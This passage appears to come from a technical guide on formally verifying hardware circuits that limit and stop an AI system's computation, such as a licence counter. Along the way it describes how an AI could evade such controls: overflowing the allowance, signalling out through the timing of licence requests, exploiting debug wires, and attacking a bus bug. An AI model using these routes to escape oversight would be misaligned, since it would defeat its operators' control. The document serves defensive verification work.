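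In P2, the same clause could hide an attack, because it also cancels checks already under way, including the check that the ports stay silent after a stop. In the circuit with one stored bit, a pulse on `reset` cleared `stopped` and reopened the network. If that circuit's property had included the clause, the tool would have cancelled the check at the moment of the attack. It would then have reported a proof, with no assumption about `reset` listed. P1 and P2 for the licence counter omit the clause, so they also cover resets that an adversary causes. If a reset refilled the allowance, P1 would fail.

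### Why a stop needs a deadline

P1, P2 and P3 are all safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact:

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a point after which no continuation can repair the violation.
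- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can continue in some way that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the strong "until" in "p U q" requires that p doesn't fail before q happens, which is safety, and that q eventually happens, which is liveness. *Introduction to SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA)* (Foster, 2020) explains that engineers use the weak operators X, G and W for safety and the strong operators F and U for liveness.

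An engineer could write the stop guarantee as a liveness property, G(stop → F halted), which requires the chip to halt at some point after every stop signal. A chip that ran for another thousand years before halting would satisfy it. No test could show a violation, because the chip might still halt later. A solver can show one only by finding a run that never halts after a stop signal. In a circuit with finitely many states, such a run eventually repeats a loop forever.

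GAROTA's main guarantee is that a chosen event, such as a sensor reading or the arrival of a network packet, makes a microcontroller run a trusted program even if malware controls all its other software. Aliaj and colleagues state this as G(trigger → F(PC = TCBmin)), where PC is the address of the instruction the processor is running and TCBmin is the address at which the trusted program begins. The proof rules out malware that blocks the program forever, but this formula sets no limit on how long the program may take to start. If a device has to stop an AI system before the system finishes sending a file, its designers also need to prove a time limit.

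A deadline turns the stop into a safety property. This assertion requires `halted` to be 1 in the cycle of the stop or one of the next ten:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) stop |-> ##[0:10] halted);
```

Once those cycles have passed without a halt, nothing later can undo the violation, so this is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. A counterexample is then a short run that an engineer can read from beginning to end.

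The deadline has to allow for the work the circuit does before it acts. Forzani's memory-bus switch needs about 1,376 cycles to authenticate a message, so it would miss a 1,000-cycle deadline even if it worked as designed. In those 1,376 cycles, two ports that each perform one operation per cycle could carry out 2,752 operations. If the licence counter had to wait that long for its stop signal, the allowance would limit the ports to 200 operations, provided no new licence arrived in the meantime. In the example, `stop` is a plain wire that needs no authentication, so P2 can require the ports to stop in the same cycle.

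RTL describes behavior in clock cycles, so a proof about it doesn't give a time in seconds. If an adversary slowed the safety circuit's clock while the AI system's processor kept running on a separate clock, the circuit could meet a ten-cycle deadline and still act too late.

### Properties that compare two runs

Containing an AI system can also mean keeping information inside the chip, such as a model's weights or the data it works on. A natural requirement is that changing a secret input must never change an output that leaves the chip. A single run cannot show whether a circuit meets this requirement, because an output such as 0110 might be harmless or might be part of a secret. The only way to tell is to check whether a different secret would have produced a different output.

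Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called such demands hyperproperties, in a paper of the same name. A hyperproperty classifies a system by the whole set of its runs, whereas an ordinary property classifies single runs as allowed or forbidden. They contrast such demands with the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. That rule is an ordinary property because a single run can break it. It is also much cruder, since it forbids messages that have nothing to do with the file.

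HyperLTL, a logic that Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extends LTL so that a formula can refer to several runs at once. If π and π′ stand for any two runs from the same starting state, the demand about secret inputs becomes:

```
∀π ∀π′:  G( public_π = public_π′ ) → G( out_π = out_π′ )
```

If the public inputs agree throughout both runs, the outputs must agree throughout too, however much the secret inputs differ. Engineers can check this with ordinary assertions by giving the tool two copies of the circuit that start in the same state:

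```
assume property (@(posedge clk) chip1.public_in == chip2.public_in);
assert property (@(posedge clk) chip1.out == chip2.out);
```

The solver can choose different secret inputs for the two copies. If it can make their outputs differ in any cycle, it has found a leak.

The licence counter would leak information if it signalled for a new licence whenever it ran out. Suppose a wire called `empty` leaves the chip and is 1 whenever the allowance is 0. The ports' requests are secret because they depend on what the AI system is computing. A licence lasts 100 cycles if both ports are busy and 200 if only port 1 is. Two such runs have the same licences and stops and both satisfy P1, P2 and P3, but the assertion fails because `empty` rises at different times. An AI system could therefore send messages by choosing when to use up its allowance. If someone outside could tell 1,024 different moments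 apart, each licence would carry 10 bits. Engineers could prevent this by making the chip signal for licences on a fixed schedule, or accept the leak and limit how often licences arrive.

Petrie raises a related concern about the off-switch, whose security blocks send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. Operators of a data centre kept isolated from outside networks may worry that the nonces carry secrets. Comparing two runs could address this if both received the same random bits. The solver would then have to show that the nonces come from those bits and don't change with the data on the chip.

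The same method works in the other direction, to show that an untrusted part of a chip can't influence a trusted one. *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees* (Mehmedagić, Fadiheh et al., 2023) applies it to Earl Grey, an open-source chip design from the OpenTitan project. The researchers added access controls and malicious components, then searched for any way those components could affect a security-critical operation. They found vulnerabilities in the access controls, fixed them, and proved that none remained in the RTL under their threat model. They didn't have to list possible attacks in advance, which is valuable when the adversary may think of some that the engineers haven't.

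Tracking information during simulation can also reveal leaks, but only in the runs that someone simulates. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) reports that researchers used this method to find a potential weakness in OpenTitan, which the project has since patched.

### What the adversary controls and what the proof assumes

The proof about the licence counter needs very few restrictions on the inputs.

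| Input | What drives it | Values allowed in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| `req1`, `req2` | The AI system's software | Any value in any cycle |
| `stop` | The monitor | Any value in any cycle |
| `valid` | The signature checker | Any value in any cycle |
| `reset` | The chip's start-up logic | 1 in the first cycle, then any value |
| `clk` | The clock generator | Regular ticks that reach every flip-flop |

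The adversary directly controls only `req1` and `req2`. Leaving `stop` and `valid` free as well strengthens the result, because P1, P2 and P3 then hold however badly the monitor or the signature checker behaves. The clock condition isn't an assumption in the code because RTL can't describe an irregular tick.

Larger designs usually need more assumptions, and other parts of the system must make each one hold. *GAROTA* assumes, for example, that memory changes only when the processor or a direct-memory-access device signals a write to that address. Aliaj and colleagues also write this assumption as an LTL formula, so engineers can compare it with a real processor. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) looks for a similar dependence in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator. It examines whether the block that handles configuration commands lacks its own check on who sent them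 and so relies on other hardware to filter them. Such a block may be safe in one chip but open to attack in another that doesn't filter the commands.

The licence counter relies on the signature checker for much of this work. P3 limits the operations after the last cycle in which `accept` was 1, and `accept` depends on `valid`. If the checker raised `valid` a second time for the same licence, `u` would restart from 0 and the licence would allow up to 400 operations without violating P3. Engineers therefore have to prove separately that the checker approves each licence only once.

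Whoever writes the properties also has to define what makes a licence valid. In Petrie's earlier firmware design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a licence is valid only if the signer used the regulator's private key. A circuit can only calculate whether the numbers in the signature satisfy an equation involving the message and the public key, and can't detect who made the signature.

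For every nonce, some signatures satisfy the equation, because otherwise the authoriser couldn't issue a licence. Suppose engineers let the solver choose the licence's bits and tried to prove that `valid` stays at 0 unless the authoriser has signed. The claim would be false, because acceptable signatures exist whether or not the authoriser has made one, and if the solver found one, it would have forged a licence.

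Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable when finding an acceptable signature without the private key would take an impractical amount of computation. A SAT proof can't establish this, because it shows whether an input exists, not how hard it is to find. With enough effort, engineers could prove that the checker evaluates the equation correctly, but the belief that nobody can forge a signature would still rest on decades of failed attempts to break such schemes.

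## Prove the properties with a SAT solver

To check each of P1, P2 and P3, a verification tool translates the licence counter into a true/false formula and adds the condition that the property fails. If the SAT solver finds a solution, that solution describes a violation. If there is no solution, the property holds in every run that the formula covers.

### Turning gates into clauses

Most solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "`op1` is 0 or `stop` is 0", at least one of which must be true. A solution must satisfy every clause.

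The counter lets port 1 operate only if `a >= 1`. Call the output of that comparison `p`, for permission. It is 1 exactly when at least one of the eight bits of `a` is 1. Nine clauses express this, with ∨ for "or":

```
¬p ∨ a0 ∨ a1 ∨ a2 ∨ a3 ∨ a4 ∨ a5 ∨ a6 ∨ a7
p ∨ ¬a0
p ∨ ¬a1
  ...
p ∨ ¬a7
```

The long clause means that if `p` is 1, some bit of `a` is 1. The eight short ones mean that if any bit is 1, so is `p`. The rest of the line for `op1` is an AND of four signals, which takes five more clauses, including `¬op1 ∨ ¬stop`.

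Now suppose the tool adds two one-variable clauses, `op1` and `stop`, which together require port 1 to operate during a stop. They contradict `¬op1 ∨ ¬stop`, so the formula has no solution, and the tool has proved that port 1 never operates in the cycle of a stop.

The tool gives every gate's output its own variable, so the formula grows in proportion to the size of the netlist. Substituting the gates' expressions into one another instead could make the formula exponentially longer.

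### Guess, propagate and learn

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so a solver can't try them all. Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which turns each dead end into a new clause. Yan demonstrates it on a small formula that includes these clauses:

```
x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x8
¬x3 ∨ ¬x7 ∨ x9
¬x7 ∨ x8 ∨ ¬x9
```

The search goes like this:

1. The solver guesses that `x1` is 0.
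2. It guesses that `x3` is 1. The top clause can now hold only if `x8` is 0, so the solver sets `x8` to 0 without guessing. This is propagation.
3. It guesses that `x2`, which appears only in other clauses, is 0.
4. It guesses that `x7` is 1. The middle clause now requires `x9` to be 1 and the bottom clause requires it to be 0, which is a conflict.
5. The solver traces the conflict to its causes: `x3` = 1, `x7` = 1 and `x8` = 0. These values can never occur together, so it adds the clause `¬x3 ∨ ¬x7 ∨ x8`.
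6. It returns to the guess about `x3` and drops the guess about `x2`, which had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause immediately sets `x7` to 0.

The learned clause follows from the original ones, so adding it removes no solutions. The solver can use it for the rest of the search, including the part where `x1` is 1. If the solver reaches a conflict that depends on no guess, the formula has no solution.

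### Searching for a violation cycle by cycle

The formula about `op1` and `stop` covered a single cycle. Bounded model checking covers longer runs by copying the circuit's gates once per cycle and connecting the stored bits at the end of each copy to the start of the next. To look for a violation of P3 after k steps, the tool asks for values that satisfy all of the following:

```
a = 0 and u = 0 in state 0          (just after reset)
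state 1 follows from state 0        (first copy of the gates)
  ...
state k follows from state k−1      (k-th copy of the gates)
u > 200 in state k                  (P3 fails)
```

The inputs are free in every cycle. If there is a solution, its input values spell out an attack. For the flawed counter, the shortest attack takes 102 steps:

| Step | What happens | `a` afterwards | `u` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
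| 0 | The circuit has just been reset | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The circuit accepts a licence | 200 | 0 |
| 2–100 | Both ports operate in each of 99 cycles | 2 | 198 |
| 101 | One port operates | 1 | 199 |
| 102 | Both ports operate | 255 | 201 |

Step 102 breaks P3, because the ports have performed 201 operations. It also breaks P1, because the allowance rises from 1 to 255 without a licence. Two busy ports then bring the allowance back down to 1, and it wraps round again. A program that leaves one port idle for a single cycle can therefore run on one licence until a stop or a reset.

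The formula for this run has 103 copies of the stored bits, one for each state from 0 to 102, so the 8-bit allowance alone takes 824 variables. The five input wires could carry about 3 × 10¹⁵³ different sequences over the 102 cycles. A search limited to 101 steps finds no error, and an engineer who took that result as a proof would approve the flawed counter.

Simulation could also catch this flaw. If both ports made requests at random and no stop, reset or new licence interrupted them, about one licence in four would end in a wrap. If a flaw appears only for one 128-bit value, only the solver has a realistic chance of finding it, because it can often derive the value from the clauses.

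If a licence allowed a billion operations instead of 200, the same flaw would lie half a billion steps deep, far beyond what any tool can unroll. A bounded search is a complete proof if it goes deep enough to reach every state the circuit can reach. For the corrected counter and `u`, 102 steps are enough, but for larger designs engineers rarely know how many steps they need.

### Why the solver usually finishes

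SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. A fast method for every SAT formula would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Yet Yan reports that solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables. They can do this because NP-completeness concerns the hardest formulas, which circuits seldom produce. But it's hard to say in advance which formulas will be easy. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) review several decades of proposed explanations of why solvers do so well, and find none that both fits real formulas and guarantees short proofs.

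Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows with the number of cycles. They unrolled 766 circuits from a public collection up to 100 times each, two steps too few to reach the flaw in the licence counter. Solving time grew in proportion to the formula's size for 333 circuits, faster than that but not exponentially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 fitted no category. With a solver that guesses and propagates but doesn't learn clauses, growth was proportional for only 169 circuits and exponential for 236.

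Singh and Zhang's groups favour the explanation that a solver can work through an easy formula piece by piece, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has found so far. They call a sequence of such summaries a proofdoor. The corrected licence counter has an obvious proofdoor. Each operation takes one unit from `a` and adds one to `u`, so `a + u` never exceeds 200, and the solver needs no other fact about the earlier cycles to reason about the later ones. A solver that derived this fact for each cycle in turn would do the same amount of work per cycle.

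Zhang and colleagues checked whether solvers pick up such summaries in order. Among circuits with proportional growth, solvers did so completely in 102 of the 133 cases where the check finished, compared with 7 of 18 among circuits with exponential growth. The check timed out on another 162 circuits, so the evidence is incomplete, but a further experiment points the same way. When the researchers shuffled the clauses of easy formulas, which hardly changes what the formulas mean, solving took about eight times as long on average.

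None of this lets an engineer tell from the RTL whether a proof will finish. Singh and colleagues show that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, or at least as hard as SAT. The safest approach is to run the solver while the safety circuit is still easy to change, and to simplify the circuit if the solver can't finish the proof.

### Proof by induction

Induction replaces the long chain of cycles with a single cycle. The tool checks that the property holds just after reset, and that if it holds in any state, it still holds one cycle later. Together, these checks cover runs of any length. The formula for the second check needs only one copy of the gates, even if a licence allows a billion operations.

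P1 passes at once on the corrected counter because it concerns a single step. The solver may start from any of the 256 values of `a`, with any inputs. A reset or a stop sets `a` to 0. Without a licence, the only other change is a subtraction. The circuit subtracts nothing when `a` is 0, at most 1 when `a` is 1, and at most 2 otherwise. This is never more than `a` contains, so `a` cannot rise.

On the flawed counter, the same check immediately returns `a` = 1 with both ports requesting. This is much quicker than searching through 102 steps, but the check doesn't show whether the circuit can ever reach `a` = 1. This circuit can, but the limitation causes a problem for P3.

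P3 requires `u` to stay at or below 200. On the corrected counter, the solver starts from `a` = 5 and `u` = 200, which P3 allows. One more operation makes `u` 201, and the induction step fails. But the real circuit never reaches that starting state, because the allowance `a` is 0 after 200 operations. Engineers call such a state a counterexample to induction. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that if the property holds, every such state must be unreachable, so the engineer has to find a fact that excludes it.

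In k-induction, the solver starts with k consecutive states that all satisfy the property and then looks for a violation. This can't prove P3, however large k is, because the circuit can idle at `a` = 5 and `u` = 200 for k cycles and then perform the operation. Some tools rule out idling by not allowing a run to visit the same state twice. The proof then works, but only at k = 202, because a run can still start from the unreachable state `a` = 255, `u` = 0 and count up one operation at a time.

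It is far easier to add the fact that excludes the false starting states: `a + u` is at most 200. (The sum needs nine bits, or it could wrap round itself.) Just after reset it is 0. If it is at most 200 before a step, the table shows why it still is afterwards:

| What happens in the cycle | Next `a` | Next `u` | Next `a + u` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence accepted | 200 | 0 | 200 |
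| Stop | 0 | `u` | At most 200 |
| No operation | `a` | `u` | Unchanged |
| One operation | `a` − 1 | `u` + 1 | Unchanged |
| Two operations | `a` − 2 | `u` + 2 | Unchanged |

The last row depends on the correction to port 2. In the flawed counter, two operations could happen at `a` = 1, which would raise `a + u` from 200 to 456. In the corrected counter, `a + u ≤ 200` is an inductive invariant because it holds at reset and every step preserves it. P3 follows, since `a` is never negative.

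The invariant doesn't have to describe the reachable states exactly. The stored bits of `a` and `u` have 65,536 combinations, of which P3 alone allows 51,456 and the invariant allows 20,301. The circuit can reach only 401 of them. A good invariant excludes the states that lead to a violation and is still simple enough to write down.

P2 also needs an extra invariant. The tool adds a stored bit to the model that becomes 1 after a stop and returns to 0 when the circuit accepts a licence. The solver then starts from a state in which this bit is 1 and `a` is 5, where a port could operate. The missing invariant is that `a` is 0 whenever the bit is 1. This holds because a stop sets `a` to 0, and `a` can't rise without a licence.

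### Finding the invariant automatically

IC3, also called property-directed reachability, looks for an invariant without an engineer's help. Su and colleagues say that it has scaled better in hardware verification than other methods that can complete a proof. It builds a series of conditions called frames. Frame 0 contains only the starting state. Frame 1 contains every state the circuit can reach within one step, frame 2 every state within two, and so on, but each frame may also contain states that the circuit can't reach. IC3 gradually removes states that lead to violations. For P3 on the corrected counter, a run could go as follows:

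1. Frame 1 begins as all states with `u` at most 200. The solver finds `a` = 5, `u` = 200 in it, one step from a violation.
2. IC3 checks whether frame 0 leads to that state. From `a` = 0 and `u` = 0, one step leads either back to the same state or to `a` = 200 and `u` = 0, so the answer is no. IC3 can remove the state.
3. Removing states one at a time would take too long, so IC3 looks for a broader reason. `u` is still 0 after one step, so its top bit, worth 128, is 0. Adding this as a clause removes every state with `u` of 128 or more. No state left in frame 1 is one step from a violation.
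4. IC3 opens frame 2 and tries to carry the clause forward. This fails, because frame 1 contains states with `u` = 127, and one more operation gives 128.
5. The solver finds `a` = 5, `u` = 200 again, now in frame 2. Frame 1 leads only to states with `u` up to 129, so IC3 adds a weaker clause that the top two bits of `u` are not both 1.
6. In later frames, clauses about `u` alone no longer work, because `u` really can reach 200. IC3 then has to remove the states that lead to `a` = 5, `u` = 200, such as `a` = 6, `u` = 199, and before that `a` = 7, `u` = 198. All of them have `a + u` = 205, and nothing reachable leads into this chain. IC3 cuts it off with clauses that involve the bits of both `a` and `u`.
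7. Eventually two neighbouring frames are identical. The condition they share holds after another step and therefore forever, so it is an inductive invariant and P3 is proved.

On the flawed counter, such a chain would lead back to frame 0, and reading it forwards would give the 102-step attack.

IC3 writes its invariants as clauses over stored bits, which can be a clumsy way to express arithmetic. An engineer can write `a + u ≤ 200` on one line, but it takes 394 clauses over the 16 bits of `a` and `u`. IC3 might find a stricter condition that needs fewer clauses. Any invariant it finds must exclude every state with `a + u` above 200, because the ports could go on to a 201st operation from any of those states.

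The problem gets much worse with wider numbers. Su and colleagues give an example with six 16-bit registers in which the proof depends on r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. For W-bit registers, the number of clauses needed to express this equation grows at least as fast as 2^W. The standard form of IC3 can therefore fail on a circuit with only 96 stored bits, even though a person could understand the argument in a minute.

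### What current tools can handle

The best public evidence on capacity comes from a competition held 13 times since 2007. In the *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) gave each tool one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task. rIC3, which won the bit-level track for safety properties, solved 274 of 330 tasks, proving 175 properties and finding violations of 99. The tools left 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks unsolved, counting those for liveness properties. They also left 171 of 640 tasks unsolved in the tracks where designs keep their numbers whole instead of splitting them into bits.

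These rates are lower than the tools would achieve in daily use, because the organisers first removed 5,412 tasks, out of 20,532, that every entrant had solved within ten seconds. In the bit-level safety track, a proof counted only if it came with a certificate that a separate program could check. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that such checks add little work.

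There is no single limit on the number of gates a tool can handle. Su's 96-bit example is hard, while the data path of a much larger circuit may be easy if the property hardly depends on it. Intel's proofs for the Core i7 covered a far bigger design, but they took many person-years of expert work. Peled, Kroening and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, write in *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) that applying the tools to large industrial designs remains a challenge, mainly because most tools reason about single bits and so can't make an argument that works for numbers of any width.

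These difficulties come from state explosion, in which each additional stored bit doubles the number of possible states. SAT-based methods don't list the states, but they often need deeper searches or longer invariants when the state space is larger. Engineers can shrink the problem in several ways, each with a tradeoff.

Engineers can split the design and prove each part separately, for example the licence counter and then the signature checker. The proof of one part then relies on assumptions about the other, which they must also prove. The protocol error that Intel's proofs missed was at a boundary between separately proved parts.

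Engineers can also remove a part and let its outputs take any value, which is called black-boxing. The licence counter's proofs already treat the signature checker this way, since `valid` can take any value in every cycle. Black-boxing is especially useful for cryptographic circuits, because a solver searching for a violation may have to work backwards from their outputs to suitable inputs, and they are designed to prevent that. Any property proved with a black box also holds with the real part. But the solver may report violations that the real part would prevent, and it can't prove anything that depends on what the part does. With the checker removed, for example, it can't show that the circuit accepts each licence only once.

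Abstraction is the more general method of replacing a part with a simpler model. If the model can do everything the real part can, and possibly more, proofs carry over to the real part, as they do with a black box. Engineers sometimes use a model that does less, for example by cutting the licence from 200 operations to 4. This works well for finding bugs, because the flawed counter then fails after 4 steps. But it proves little about the full-size counter, because it would miss an error in the upper bits of the subtraction.

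### Letting language models propose invariants

Finding the right invariant requires understanding what a design is for, and researchers have begun to use language models for this task. FMCAD, a leading conference on hardware verification, widened its 2026 call for papers to include AI methods that infer invariants (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026, *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*).

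Peled and colleagues gave models a design and a property and asked for lemmas, extra facts that would make the property inductive. A conventional tool discarded any lemma that was false within 30 steps of the start, then used a SAT solver to search the rest for a set that completed the proof. In one version, the model had up to seven tries and was told after each one which of its lemmas had failed.

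This version solved 98 of 109 tasks when the researchers pooled the results of six models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94. About a fifth of the 6,251 lemmas it proposed were false within 30 steps or couldn't be checked, but a false lemma can't lead to a false proof. On the flawed licence counter, the claim that `a` never exceeds 200 would pass the 30-step filter, because it doesn't fail until step 102, but it would still fail the induction check.

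The comparison with ordinary tools is less impressive than it first looks. Peled's group called 31 of the tasks challenging, and the models solved 27 of them within an hour. A task counted as challenging if at least one of three leading tools failed to prove it within ten minutes, so another tool may have found it easy. The open-source tool rIC3 solved one queue design in 0.15 seconds, while the language models took more than three minutes. Given an hour each, the three conventional tools between them solved all but one of the 31 tasks, and the language models did solve that one. Most of the challenging tasks were small counters, similar to the licence counter. The models struggled with variants that needed an additional lemma about overflow, the kind of error that breaks the flawed version. The researchers also warn that the models' training data may have included answers to some tasks,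 and that the tasks may not represent industrial designs.

Su and colleagues' system, CIll, proved that two small but complete open-source processor cores, NERV and PicoRV32, comply with a public formal specification of the RISC-V instruction set. The researchers believe no earlier model checker had done this. CIll gives a language model each counterexample to induction and prompts it for an invariant that rules the counterexample out. IC3 then tries to complete the proof of each suggested invariant before CIll returns to the model. The proofs replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, so they don't show that the cores multiply or divide correctly.

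Peled's group found that showing the model counterexamples made results worse, possibly because the messages became much longer. CIll relies on counterexamples, but lets the model look up individual signals in the recorded run, which may avoid that problem.

For a circuit as small as the licence counter, the designer can probably write the invariants faster than a model can. Models could help more when the circuit is larger or somebody else designed it. They don't need to be trustworthy for this work, even if one of them is the AI system that the circuit is meant to stop, because the solver checks every invariant they suggest. This protection is lost if the tool assumes a suggested invariant without proving it, or if the model can also edit the properties.

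## Check that a passed proof means what it seems to

When a tool reports that P1, P2 and P3 hold, it has found no violation among the runs that the assumptions allow. The result looks the same if the assumptions allow almost no runs, if no property forbids the attack, or if the search stopped too early, so engineers test the proof as well as the circuit.

### A circuit that never operates

Suppose an engineer is working on how the licence counter handles stops, and adds an assumption to keep licences out of the way:

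```
assume property (@(posedge clk) !valid);
```

If the engineer forgets to remove it, the circuit in the model never accepts a licence. The allowance stays at 0 after reset and neither port ever operates, so P1, P2 and P3 all pass. They also pass on the flawed counter, whose error appears only when the allowance is 1. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning it passes only because the situation it covers can never arise in the model.

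Many commercial tools check for a simple form of vacuity. For an assertion that begins "if `stop` is 1", they check that `stop` can be 1 in at least one run. This check doesn't help here, because the monitor can still raise `stop`. P1 applies to cycles without a licence, which now means every cycle, and P3 has no "if" part to check.

A better test asks the solver for runs in which the circuit does its job:

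```
cover property (@(posedge clk) op1);
cover property (@(posedge clk) op2);
cover property (@(posedge clk) u == 200);
cover property (@(posedge clk) stop && a > 0);
```

For each `cover` statement, the solver looks for a run that reaches the condition and reports the condition as unreachable if none exists. With the leftover assumption, all four conditions are unreachable. Without it, the solver finds a run in which a port operates in the second cycle after reset.

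Assumptions can also contradict each other. That leaves no runs to check, so every property passes, even one that requires 0 to equal 1. Engineers can add such a property as a test, because it should fail unless the assumptions conflict.

### Assumptions that exclude the attack

An assumption can leave the circuit working normally and still hide the flaw. Suppose the software that shares out work between the ports always uses them in pairs, and an engineer writes this into the model:

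```
assume property (@(posedge clk) req1 == req2);
```

The allowance now falls by 2 at a time and is never 1. The flawed counter passes P1, P2 and P3, and all four `cover` conditions are reachable. But the AI system controls that software and can break the pattern at any time.

Engineers can catch this by writing cover properties for the adversary's moves as well as for the circuit's normal operation. Here, `cover property (@(posedge clk) req1 && !req2)` would come back unreachable. They can also compare the assumptions with the list of inputs the adversary controls, since no assumption should restrict `req1` or `req2`. Finally, they can remove the assumptions one at a time and rerun the proof. If it still passes, the removed assumption was unnecessary, but if it fails, the counterexample shows behavior the assumption had excluded, and engineers can check whether anything in the real system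 prevents it.

### A bounded search reported as a proof

The flawed counter first misbehaves after 102 steps, so a search limited to 80 steps misses the flaw. The limit would appear in the tool's log, but someone summarizing the result might just call the circuit "formally verified". *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) searched eight test cases to depths of 15 to 500 cycles, and used 80 for half of them. Such limits are reasonable for finding bugs, but anyone relying on the result as a proof should ask for the inductive invariant, or for an argument that the search was deep enough to reach every state.

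### A property that nobody wrote

Suppose the chip's designers want to test the counter without signing licences, and add a wire called `debug` that can refill the allowance:

```
assign accept = (valid | debug) & ~stop;
```

P1, P2 and P3 still hold, because they treat anything that raises `accept` as a licence. Whoever controls `debug` can run the chip forever. (P1 would have caught a debug port that wrote to `a` directly, because the allowance would have risen without `accept`.) The missing property is that the circuit accepts a licence only when the signature checker has approved one:

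```
assert property (@(posedge clk) accept |-> valid);
```

Mutation testing helps to find such gaps. Engineers make a small change to the circuit, producing a mutant, and run the proofs again. If every property still passes, either the change was harmless or the properties are missing something. Here are seven mutants of the corrected licence counter, without the `debug` wire:

| Change to the circuit | Properties that fail |
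|---|---|
| Port 2 may operate when `a` is 1 | P1, P3 |
| A stop no longer sets `a` to 0 | P2 |
| Operations no longer lower `a` | P3 |
| `accept` ignores `valid` and is 1 whenever `stop` is 0 | None |
| A licence sets `a` to 100 | None |
| Port 1 may operate in the cycle of a licence | None |
| `accept` ignores `stop` | None |

The mutant that ignores `valid` survives because no property connects `accept` to `valid`. The same gap lets the `debug` wire go undetected. The mutant that sets `a` to 100 is safe but gives users half of what they were promised, so it fails the check that `u` can reach 200.

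If port 1 operates in the cycle of a licence, it uses a unit of the old allowance that the new licence is about to overwrite. The limit of 200 still holds, but the circuit breaks the rule that neither port operates in that cycle. P1 to P3 don't include that rule, but engineers could add it as another assertion.

The last mutant is harmless. If a stop and a licence arrive together, the circuit still sets `a` to 0, so the ports behave exactly as before. Engineers have to recognise such cases themselves, which can take a long time in a large design.

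A good result can also be misleading. Zheng and colleagues warn that easily detected mutants inflate the score, and that realistic errors are hard to generate in large numbers. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a system that uses language models to create bugs. It describes the traditional method as applying fixed changes to the code's syntax, with little regard for what the design does. Changing one operator at a time, for instance, would never add a `debug` wire. The properties may also detect every mutant and still be wrong if the designer and whoever wrote the properties misunderstood the guarantee in the same way.

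### The HardFails study

*HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) measured how well experts and commercial tools find security bugs in chip designs. It used 31 bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source design with a small processor, memory and interfaces. The researchers, some of whom worked at Intel, planted some of the bugs and based most of those on published vulnerabilities. The other bugs were already in the design.

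Fifty-four teams, seven of them from industry, entered a 2018 competition to find such bugs. It began with two months of work on a simpler chip and ended with eight hours on PULPissimo. Teams could use any method, but most relied on reading the code and simulating it. One tried an open-source formal tool and had little success.

The researchers then tried to find all 31 bugs with JasperGold, a leading commercial tool for formal verification. Although they already knew what and where the bugs were, they could write suitable properties for only 17, and the tool found 15.

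The size of the design explains some of the failures. When the researchers loaded the whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed. But it found a bug that involved 68 modules, and 12 of the 16 bugs it missed involved a single module of fewer than 800 lines. One of those 12 was a debug interface with no password. A small safety circuit can have the same problem, because the difficulty was often in stating what the circuit must not do.

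Formal verification also found bugs that the teams missed, such as a unit that compared only 31 of the 32 bits of a password. Both methods missed five bugs. One of these left an encryption key in unprotected memory, and the tool could not detect it from the RTL because firmware determines where the key is stored.

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, shows how a program could exploit a bug that no team had found. PULPissimo's memory bus could lose track of an error while it was busy with another request. An ordinary program could flood the bus with invalid requests until a second program's forbidden write went through, and then use such writes to take over the machine. The researchers found the bug with JasperGold, but only with considerable effort and because they already knew where it was. An AI system that can run programs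 could carry out the same attack without physical access to the hardware.

The 48% detection rate depends on which bugs the researchers chose, on a single company's tool, and on the state of that tool before 2019, so it isn't a general measure of formal verification. The researchers also argued that industry tools could not express leaks through timing. Comparing two copies of a circuit cycle by cycle can express many of these leaks, including the one through the licence counter's `empty` wire, although it doubles the amount of logic to analyse.

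No one appears to have repeated HardFails in a controlled way with current tools. The closest work is *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes one group's entries in three later competitions that used versions of the OpenTitan security chip with planted bugs. The group combined simulation, formal verification, automatic code checks, random testing and language models. Simulation revealed that debug functions stayed on in chips set to their production state. A formal check of information flow found that software could read parts of an encryption key. Paria and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough, but they don't report how many bugs each method missed, so their results can't show whether the tools have improved.

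### Checking the solver's answer

A proof can also be wrong because the solver has a bug. SAT solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and random testing has exposed wrong answers in several of them. If a solver reports a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the clauses. If it reports that there is no solution, it has to supply a certificate, a record of the steps it took to reach that result, which another program can verify.

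The certificate consists mainly of the clauses the solver learned. For example, the solver in the earlier demonstration learned the third clause here from the first two:

```
A:        ¬x3 ∨ ¬x7 ∨ x9
B:        ¬x7 ∨ x8 ∨ ¬x9
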